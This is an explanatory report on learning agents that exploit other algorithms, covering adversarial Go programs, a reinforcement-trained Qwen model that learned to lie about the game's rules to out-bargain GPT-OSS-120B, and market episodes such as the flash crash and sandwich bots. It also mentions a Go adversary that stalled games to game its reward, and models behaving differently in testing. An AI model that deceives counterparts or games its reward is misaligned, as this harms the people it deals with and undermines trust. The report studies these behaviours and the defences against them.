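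The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then captured the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. Against the unrepaired KataGo, this "cyclic" adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

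KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the likely cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group's survival usually depends on its eyes, the empty points it encloses, and players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by the four corners around it. That shortcut fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so its network evaluates them using patterns learned from ordinary groups.

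The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then used its method to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The adversary did less well against two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An attack learned against one program may therefore work less often against others that share the weakness.

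### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair along with two defences of their own. For one of these, they ran nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the defender. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

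| Defended program | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
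| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The gift adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This revives one of the adversary's dead groups without needing a ring. More search helps KataGo more against this trick than against the cyclic ones, probably because this one takes only a few moves. But 512 visits is already well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

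In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift adversary and the new cyclic adversary to the training data. The May 2024 network then won all 200 test games against the gift adversary at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The larger cyclic adversary in the table trained against this May 2024 network, and its training needed only 9% as much computing as KataGo's.

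The nine-round defence had a similar problem. Each new defender learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but this didn't carry over to new adversaries, even though nearly all of them used some kind of ring. To a person, the rings look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with. The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so running many more rounds would take a lot of computing.

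The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does, so training may never correct a mistake they share.

In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of rings, eyes and capturing races to cover them all with examples. KataGo has also released transformer networks of its own. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, they misread complicated fights less often. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, the new design alone probably won't remove the weakness.

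### A small language model that out-bargained a large one

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, but agents that trade or negotiate can usually both gain from a deal. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested such a case with a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1 point. The players exchange one message each, then propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

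| Winning hand asks for | Losing hand asks for | Winning hand earns | Losing hand earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each player can expect the winning hand half the time. If both are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times its size. Qwen was rewarded for the points it scored. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap kept growing. The result is an average of three runs, each taking about 56 hours on a single graphics processor.

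Sometimes the small model lied about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. If the victim believes such a lie and gives up all ten coins, the players move from the table's second row to its third, so the liar gains 5 points and the victim loses 50.

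GPT-OSS-120B was set to low reasoning effort, and in the published example it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and didn't consider that the other player might be lying. A model that reasoned for longer might have caught the lie. Piche and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, though they had the resources for only one run.

### What Advantage Alignment changes

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen with Advantage Alignment, a method that makes an agent's learning depend on how its actions affect the other player. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better things went for the agent afterwards than they usually do. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Apart from a constant discount factor, the rule is:

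credit for an action = A + β × B × P

A is the agent's advantage from the action, B is the other player's advantage in the same turn, and P is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier turns, weighted toward recent turns. The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose β is 1 and an action costs the agent 1 point but gives the other player 2. If the game has gone well for the agent, with P = 3, the credit is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and the agent becomes more likely to be generous in that situation. If the game has gone badly, with P = −3, the credit is −1 + 2 × (−3) = −7, and the agent becomes less likely to be generous. Over many games it learns something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates with cooperative players and punishes greedy ones. The agent needs access to both players' rewards only during training.

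Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new Qwen model against them. The new model could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. Knowing the game well doesn't explain the agents' resistance, because other Qwen agents that had trained on the same game, to maximise the two players' combined points, earned only 17.5 points a round against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents lost to greedy agents only narrowly, by 26.2 points to 30.0.

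The training meant to protect agents from exploitation also taught them to take some advantage of generous partners. Against agents trained for combined points, they took 44.9 points a round and left their partners 37.1. The training was also unreliable. In two of the eight runs, the agents became purely greedy, which also made them hard to exploit but gave up the gains from cooperation. When the method was tried on another model, Olmo 3, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

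### Training against varied opponents

If self-play leaves blind spots because the opponent is always the same, more varied opponents might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one way to vary them, MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and the setting of each practice game together. Tseng and colleagues suggest training Go programs with methods that maintain a population of strategies, but didn't test this.

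The evidence from language models is mixed. Piche and colleagues had their agents play about half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. In a bargaining game without messages, these agents cooperated and scored about 111 on average, while agents trained without the earlier versions scored about 83, roughly what greedy agents get. In Trust-and-Split, removing the earlier versions made almost no difference. When the researchers kept the earlier versions but removed the Advantage Alignment term, the agents ended up greedy in every run.

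Weis and colleagues, by contrast, got agents to cooperate using plain reward by mixing in opponents with random rules. Earlier copies of an agent probably share many of its habits, so they may offer less variety than random opponents. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the kind of network, so comparing them doesn't show how much variety is enough.

### Does it matter that researchers built the adversaries on purpose?

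These researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the exploitation was intentional in the sense used here. They also gave the adversary advantages that a pricing bot on the open market doesn't have. They chose the victim, froze it, and let the adversary play as many games against it as it needed. In Go, they also let the adversary query the victim's network.

But the researchers didn't choose these tricks. They didn't tell the Go adversary about rings or tell the bargaining model to lie about scissors. The gift adversary even began doing something its trainers didn't want, dragging games out with long repetitive fights until they hit the move limit. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions that only looked like wins, so they made games that hit the limit count as worse than an ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

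The bargaining experiment is the closest to ordinary commercial practice. A company could run much the same experiment, without meaning to exploit the model, by training a purchasing agent to save money in a simulator where GPT-OSS-120B plays the seller. The objection is therefore weaker here than in Go, where the training method was designed to defeat one particular program.

The experiments show that even very strong systems can have serious weaknesses, and that an agent can learn to exploit them from reward alone if it can practise on a fixed copy of the system. They don't show how often deployed agents find such weaknesses without help. KataGo's history suggests that some are hard to find by accident. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. Their cyclic adversary needed about 2,200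 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while the bargaining model needed two or three.

These experiments also do not show what happens when the victim can learn too. In the nine-round Go experiment, the two sides took turns training, so each adversary still faced a frozen defender. When Piche and colleagues let copies of the same model learn together in Trust-and-Split, neither gained a lasting advantage. The models told the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins. The lie about scissors emerged against an opponent whose weights never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest using defenders that update while the adversary is still learning, but they have not tested one.

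## What have trading algorithms done to each other in real markets?

Unlike the adversaries that beat KataGo, trading algorithms usually can't train against an opponent that doesn't change. Outsiders rarely see the code, so they often can't tell whether an algorithm learned a behaviour or a programmer wrote it. But exchanges and blockchains record the trades, and regulators and researchers have used these records to work out roughly who gained at whose expense.

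### Order books, market makers and fast traders

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy and sell at specific prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.02. Someone who wants a share immediately pays $10.02, while someone who can wait adds an offer to the book. The exchange fills the best-priced offers first, and the oldest first when prices are equal. A market maker keeps offers on both sides and earns the 2-cent gap (the spread) each time it buys from one trader and sells to another.

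A market maker can lose money in two main ways. If nearly everyone is selling, it ends up holding a lot of shares while their price falls. And if news makes a share worth $10.05 while the market maker is still offering to sell at $10.02, a faster trader can take the offer before it is canceled and gain 3 cents. Traders call this second case sniping, or latency arbitrage.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examined every account that traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, over four days ending on 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. Only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts met the paper's definition of a high-frequency trader, but they accounted for 34% of trading volume in the first three days. When they bought more than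 they sold in one second, the price tended to rise in the next, as one would expect if they were sniping slower market makers, buying from them before they could raise their prices.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the E-mini lost about 5% in around five minutes, with no news to explain it, and then recovered almost as quickly.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's algorithm starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
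| 2:40 | Offers to buy are down to 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | With about 1,000 contracts left on the buying side, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
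| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the crash |

These details come from the official report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and from figures that the SEC's Gregg Berman gave in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). Kirilenko and colleagues quote the report, as does FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

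The mutual fund company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is sensible as long as high volume means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, fast traders slowed the fall at first by buying some of the contracts, but then began passing them back and forth among themselves. For every extra 1,000 contracts traded this way, the algorithm aimed to sell another 90. Kyle concludes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this trading sped up the sale and probably pushed the price down further.

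The fast traders could not have absorbed the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and that slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts in a hurry as the price dropped. Statistically, their holdings moved with the price in the same way as on the three days before, so they seem to have kept trading as they normally did even though market conditions were unusual.

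Individual shares collapsed slightly later, when many of the firms that normally buy them withdrew. These firms told Berman's team that they had hit their risk limits, or that prices were moving so fast they suspected a fault in their data. Procter & Gamble's shares had already fallen 23%, and within another minute they were 36% below their earlier price. A few more traders looking to profit from other people's mistakes would have helped. Berman notes that buyers across the whole market offered less than $25 million for the shares at the 23% discount, though the price rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes.

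Some of the selling pressure was deliberate manipulation. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, used a program that placed large sell orders and kept changing them so that almost none would trade. This practice, called spoofing, gives other traders and their algorithms a false signal that more selling is coming. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to Hedgeweek's account of the court order, the program's orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the book before Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 New York time.

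The admission doesn't settle whether the spoofing caused the crash. In another paper with the main title *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) analysed the order book millisecond by millisecond. They found that order imbalances well away from the current price, where Sarao had placed his orders, had almost no effect on later prices. They think the large sale and an already unsettled market are enough to explain the crash, though they can't rule out that some algorithms reacted to the fake orders.

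They also found that public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, became increasingly out of date during the crash. The recovery began just after the late reports started being labelled as delayed. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the delays drove traders away or were only a symptom of the rush. Berman's interviews suggest the delays were a symptom, at least for individual shares, because most firms that make markets in them got their prices directly from the exchanges.

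The mutual fund company certainly lost money. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Zhou Yueshen, drawing on work with Albert Menkveld, estimates the excess cost of its trades at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6% of the value of the sale. Much of that probably went to traders who bought the contracts cheaply and either waited for the recovery or sold something equivalent elsewhere. At one point a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than someone else was offering to pay for SPY. But Yueshen attributes much of the cost to a breakdown in trading between markets, which the seller's algorithm didn't necessarily cause.

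The price collapse is therefore best described as a feedback loop between the seller's rule and the fast traders' habits, each of which made the other's effects worse. There was also some exploitation, because buyers profited from an algorithm that sold at any price, but nothing suggests that they had to learn its rule first. The spoofing was a deliberate attack, regardless of its effect.

### Knight Capital's runaway orders

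The source of the error was much clearer at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins its account in 2003.

Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven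 of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

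Every trade Knight made had someone on the other side. A market maker's program, for example, might offer shares at $10.02 and receive one buy order after another. It would raise its price to $10.05 and then $10.10, because it is running out of shares and because steady buying often means that the buyer knows something. When the buying stopped and the price fell back to $10.00, the program would replace the shares it had sold, and the market maker would keep the difference. The program can do this without knowing who the buyer is, since orders on an exchange generally don't carry the sender's name. That morning, the prices of 37 stocks changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

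Knight lost about $1.16 for each of the 397 million shares traded. The SEC found that some other traders got better prices than they otherwise would have and some got worse ones. An investor buying the same stock as Knight also paid too much, despite making no mistake.

Firms that gained from Knight's orders were exploiting a systematic error, and most of them could have done so unintentionally by leaving their programs running. Some traders may have noticed the strange orders and traded against them on purpose, but the records would look much the same either way. Power Peg was a fault in code that people wrote, so Knight's case doesn't show one algorithm learning to exploit a weakness that another had learned.

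### Bots that jump ahead on blockchains

Transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, are traditionally visible to everyone while they wait to be added to the next block. Bots scan these waiting transactions, work out what each one will do, and pay fees to get their own transactions placed ahead of it. Some copy another trader's profitable transaction so that theirs goes through first. Others carry out a sandwich attack, buying just before the victim buys and selling just after. The attack works because many exchanges on Ethereum set prices with a formula that raises the price after each purchase.

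*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, in which the victim wanted to swap ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, for a token with the name RATO:

| Position in block | Trader | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bot | 1.587 ETH | 319.5 million RATO |
| 11 | Victim | 0.830 ETH | 157.4 million RATO |
| 12 | Bot | 319.5 million RATO | 1.642 ETH |

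The bot took in about $128 more than it had spent. By the paper's calculation, the victim would have received 167.1 million RATO without the bot, about 6% more than it did. This calculation uses the bot's average price, but the victim's smaller order would have pushed the price up less, so the true loss was probably slightly higher. The data provider EigenPhi recorded an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

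The people who run sandwich bots set out to profit from other people's orders, so the exploitation is intentional even though nobody picks the victims. Intent is harder to judge when a bot copies any profitable transaction, because the operator may not know what the bot has copied or from whom. Such a general rule can also leave the bot open to deliberate attack, since someone could offer what looks like an easy profit on a token that the bot can buy but can't resell.

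Estimates of how much these bots extract depend on what researchers count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one study that found $18.41 million in front-running profits across more than 11 million Ethereum blocks. Another estimated about $675 million before September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it adds blocks. The larger figure also includes arbitrage between exchanges, which can be done without a victim.

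Many traders now use private channels to keep their orders out of public view, but these channels aren't fully safe. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private orders in November and December 2024. The victims lost $409,236, about $140 per attack, and the attackers made $293,786. One bot carried out nearly two-thirds of the private front-running. *No Place to Hide* (2026) found 30,607 such attacks by seven bots, which mostly operated one after another. Similarities in their code and the history of who deployed them indicate that they all belong to the same entity. Fees took 86% of gross profit for one bot active in 2024 but only 30% for one still active in 2026, probably because Ethereum's fees fell.

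*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined apparent sandwich attacks on Ethereum's secondary networks, which process transactions separately and keep waiting orders private. Most of those from January to September 2025 roughly broke even or lost a little money, and were probably something else, such as ordinary arbitrage. Counting them all as attacks without checking the profits would therefore have greatly overstated the exploitation.

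### Is this just useful arbitrage?

One defence of these algorithms is that they are doing ordinary arbitrage. A trader who buys something underpriced pushes its price up towards what it is worth, so later traders get a more accurate price. The losses also give firms a reason to repair bad software or stop using it.

Evidence from the 2010 crash supports part of this defence. Yueshen and Menkveld found that prices for the same stocks moved apart across markets before the crash, and that the stocks where arbitrage broke down first were the first to crash. In Knight's case, the traders on the other side supplied the shares that its server kept ordering, and without them prices would probably have moved even further. Knight also lost a lot of money because of its poor testing, and its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm, less than a year later.

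Sandwich attacks are much harder to justify this way. The RATO bot bought and sold the same number of tokens within one block, so the price ended almost where the victim's order alone would have left it. The bot profited at the victim's expense without correcting the price. Such losses also drive out users, not just bad software. *Sandwiched and Silent* found that 7.5% of users stopped trading for at least 60 days after their first sandwich on the public network, though some of them would presumably have left anyway.

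Latency arbitrage is a better test, because it does remove outdated prices and researchers have measured what it costs. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from nine weeks in 2015, covering the shares of 350 large UK companies. The sample contains 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Ordinary order-book data show only successful orders and cancellations, but these messages also include failed attempts, which show when several programs raced to take or cancel the same offer.

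Shares in the 100 largest companies each had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, but the average prize was only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winning trade was at a loss one second later.

The six most active firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking but had posted only 42% of the offers taken, so in much of the racing they were taking other firms' outdated offers before those firms could cancel them.

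Aquilina and colleagues find that race profits amount to a tax of 0.53 basis points (0.0053%) on trading outside races, or £53 on a £1 million trade. Market makers who expect to be sniped set wider spreads, so other traders pay. The researchers calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%. Extending their results to stock markets worldwide, they estimate that race profits total around $5 billion a year.

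In return for this money, other traders get a price correction a few millionths of a second sooner. If the winner had stayed out, another program would usually have taken the offer almost immediately, or the market maker would have cancelled it.

Latency races are poor at weeding out bad trading systems. Budish, Cramton and Shim, whose theory Aquilina and colleagues build on, showed that sniping (trading on an outdated offer before its owner can cancel it) is profitable even when every firm has the same information and equally fast equipment, because the exchange processes messages one at a time. If ten equally fast firms react to the same news and one of them posted the outdated offer, that firm has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time, so it usually loses without having made a mistake. A slower firm loses every time, but it can still break even if its spread is wide enough. Some of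 what looks like exploitation of market makers is therefore a cost that the exchange's design creates and that other investors pay through wider spreads.

Supporters of fast trading can reply that £53 on a £1 million trade is small. Aquilina and colleagues agree with supporters that the move from human to electronic trading made markets cheaper overall, but note that most of the savings seem to have come by the mid-2000s. They also argue that exchanges could keep the benefits and remove the races by processing orders in frequent batches. The $5 billion figure is less certain than the London results because it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015 to the whole world.

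## Do trading agents that learn discover exploitative strategies?

Trading agents that learn do discover exploitative strategies in simulations. It is harder to say whether they do in real markets, because trading firms still seldom let a learning agent choose its own trades. People wrote the rules behind the 2010 sell-off and Knight's runaway orders, and sandwich bot operators decide in advance what kind of profit their bots look for.

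### How far firms let agents learn to trade

Trading firms use machine learning widely, but much of it only improves their forecasts. A program might learn from past data that a share tends to rise after a certain pattern of orders, and a human-written rule then decides whether to buy. An agent with a learned policy chooses the trades itself and repeats what has made money, so it can find a strategy that nobody at the firm has considered.

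The boundary isn't sharp, since a forecasting model can also learn patterns in how another program trades. In 2010, such a model could in principle have learned that heavy trading in one minute meant more selling in the next. Its owner would then have profited from the mutual fund company's algorithm without using a learning agent.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that autonomous AI trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production". It also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*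 (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue and partly because the business depends on human relationships. Traders have an interest in saying this, but their view is consistent with Breeden's.

Outside researchers can't check any of this from trading records. As Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

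### What the Bank of England has warned about

Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that "deep trading agents" could make markets more volatile or collude in ways that escape detection.

In its April 2025 publication, the committee went further, writing that more autonomous models might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies, and that this could set off price movements or make them larger. It added that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely, possibly without the people in charge intending it or knowing about it. The committee presented both as future scenarios and cited no case of either.

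Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and Breeden replied in a letter that it was working with foreign counterparts to study how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

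By then the Bank's main concern was herding, in which many agents do the same thing at once. In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could worsen a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. She didn't return to the idea of agents exploiting other firms' strategies. Hall's list in November 2026 was broader and included collusion, volatility and a threat to liquidity, meaning the ready supply of offers to buy and sell, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

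Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Its summary links those incidents to cyber and operational risks, so they aren't evidence about trading. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank also considered how agents at different institutions could affect markets when they interact or respond to similar information.

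AI agents may be able to exploit people more easily than they can exploit other programs. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can work out how people think and are likely to react, but that people may not be able to predict what the agents will do. He thinks this could put even central banks at a disadvantage when they deal with the markets.

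### Speculators that learn to hold back

The most detailed evidence on learning traders comes from two simulation projects by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The first, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market with four kinds of participant. Speculators receive information about what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, long-term investors ignore new information, and a market maker takes the other side of trades. The researchers then replaced the speculators with learning algorithms.

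These algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state of the market. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry. In its standard form the rule is:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next state)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest value in the table, but sometimes it tries another at random. It makes these random choices less often as its estimates improve.

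A simplified example shows what the speculators can gain by trading less aggressively. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is worth $103. Every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | First buys | Second buys | Final price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise immediate profit | 1,000 | 1,000 | $102.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
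| Both hold back | 750 | 750 | $101.50 | $1,125 | $1,125 |
| Only the second holds back | 1,125 | 750 | $101.88 | $1,266 | $844 |

Both trading algorithms earn more if both limit their buying, but each is then tempted to buy more. In the simulations, their profits rose above the competitive level when the market had very little noise or a lot of it, but not at levels in between. Goldstein explains that the higher profits arise differently in the two cases.

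When there was little noise, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. They held back while the price stayed within a threshold and traded aggressively once it moved past. In the example, a price of $101.88 instead of $101.50 would show that somebody had bought too much. That trader would gain an extra $141 once, then lose $125 in every round of the punishment.

With a lot of noise, a price of $101.88 could be due to chance, so this strategy no longer works. The algorithms still traded cautiously, because a few bad results had lowered their estimates of what aggressive trades were worth. Suppose an algorithm values an aggressive trade at $1,000 and a cautious one at $900, and gives each new result a weight of α = 0.1. A random price move then makes one aggressive trade lose $2,000. Ignoring future profits, the estimate for aggressive trades falls to 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = $700.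 The algorithm switches to cautious trades, and once it stops experimenting, it never tries an aggressive trade again, so the estimate stays too low. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the algorithm keeps making that trade and updating its value. Aggressive trades also lose more when the price moves the wrong way, so the algorithm is most likely to drop those.

Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both count as collusion here because the speculators gain together while the market becomes less liquid and prices become less informative. In the example, when the speculators hold back, the price stays $1.50 below the share's true value instead of $1.00.

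The second mechanism also leaves the algorithms with a learned weakness. They don't check for cheating or punish it, so a rival that bought more could earn the larger profit in the table's last row every round.

### Speculators that exploit trend followers

The second project, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, is by the same three economists and looks for exploitation more directly. It adds positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. It also includes arbitrageurs, who normally bet against mispriced assets but here have limited capacity to do so. The speculators use a more sophisticated method, "coupled" Q-learning, which lets them anticipate how events will develop and plan ahead.

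When good news arrives, these speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's new value. The trend followers then buy because the price has risen. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back. Suppose the news raises a share's value from $100 to $103. If the speculators buy at an average of $102 and sell at an average of $105, they make $3 a share, and a trend follower who paid $105 owns a share worth $103. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

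The speculators never communicate, and nobody tells them to manipulate the price. Goldstein reports that the mechanism that coordinates them resembles the price-trigger strategy but is more complicated. They need a mechanism like this because any one of them could do better by selling just before the others. The simpler algorithms, which only react to past results, didn't produce this pattern.

This is exploitation because the speculators profit from a systematic error by the trend followers. The speculators are also colluding, using a feedback loop that they set off themselves. But the trend followers are a fixed part of the model, so they could not adapt, just as the frozen copy of KataGo could not adapt to the adversaries that beat it. Real investors who kept losing this way might change their strategy or run out of money.

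Economists have known for decades that fully rational speculators may push prices further when they expect trend followers to join in. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that learn, on exchanges that set prices by formula. Whether the agents amplify a trend depends partly on where their learning starts. The evidence is theoretical, with simulations to check the formulas.

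Goldstein argues that these simulations are a good guide to real markets because algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know they are in an experiment. That is a reasonable assumption for Q-learning, which only updates a table, but a less safe one for language models. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing. A harder problem is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. If real speculators come and go, change their software or trade against opponents who adapt, they may never settle into the pattern seen in the simulations.

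### Can an agent discover manipulation by accident?

How a firm trains its agent partly determines what the agent can discover. Firms usually test a strategy by backtesting, which means calculating what it would have earned at past prices. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, points out that an agent can't learn manipulation this way, because past prices stay the same whatever it does, so it never learns that its own orders can move a price.

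Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to train an agent in an artificial market where the agent's trades affected prices. The algorithm generates many strategies, keeps the most profitable, and combines or alters them to make the next set. Mizuta had not designed the agent to manipulate prices, but it learned that manipulation was profitable.

Backtesting is therefore a partial safeguard. An agent trained this way can still learn to profit from habits that show up in old data, such as a tendency to sell at the end of the month, but it can't learn to provoke errors that other traders would not otherwise have made. The adversaries beat KataGo by provoking errors of this kind. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, or that trains in a realistic simulator, can learn to do the same.

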